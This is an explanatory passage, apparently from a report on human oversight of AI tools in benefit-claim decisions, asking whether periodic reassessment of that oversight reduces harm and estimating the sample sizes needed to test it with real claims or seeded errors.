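### Has anyone tested whether reassessment reduces harm?

No published study appears to have tested whether reassessing human oversight of AI periodically, such as every six months, reduces harm. Research does support parts of the argument for reassessment. For example, people miss more targets when targets are rare. The Gujarat experiment shows that better audits can reduce harm, but it compared ways of auditing factories, so it is only an analogy.

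Testing directly whether reassessment reduces uncorrected errors would require checking many claims because such errors are rare. Suppose a tool gets 1% of claims wrong, and reassessment reduces the share of these errors that reviewers miss from 40% to 30%. Uncorrected errors would then fall from 0.4% of claims to 0.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to check about 55,000 claims with reassessment and 55,000 without. At ten minutes per claim, this would take more than 18,000 hours. Claims from the same office tend to resemble one another, so researchers would need to check even more.

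A study using seeded errors would need only about 350 of them in each group to detect the same improvement in the catch rate, again before allowing for similarities within offices, but it would measure detection, not harm. A ministry with dozens of offices could combine the two methods. If it could not reassess every office at once, it could choose the order at random, seed errors in all of them, and compare successful appeals and reopened refusals between the offices it had reassessed and those still waiting.
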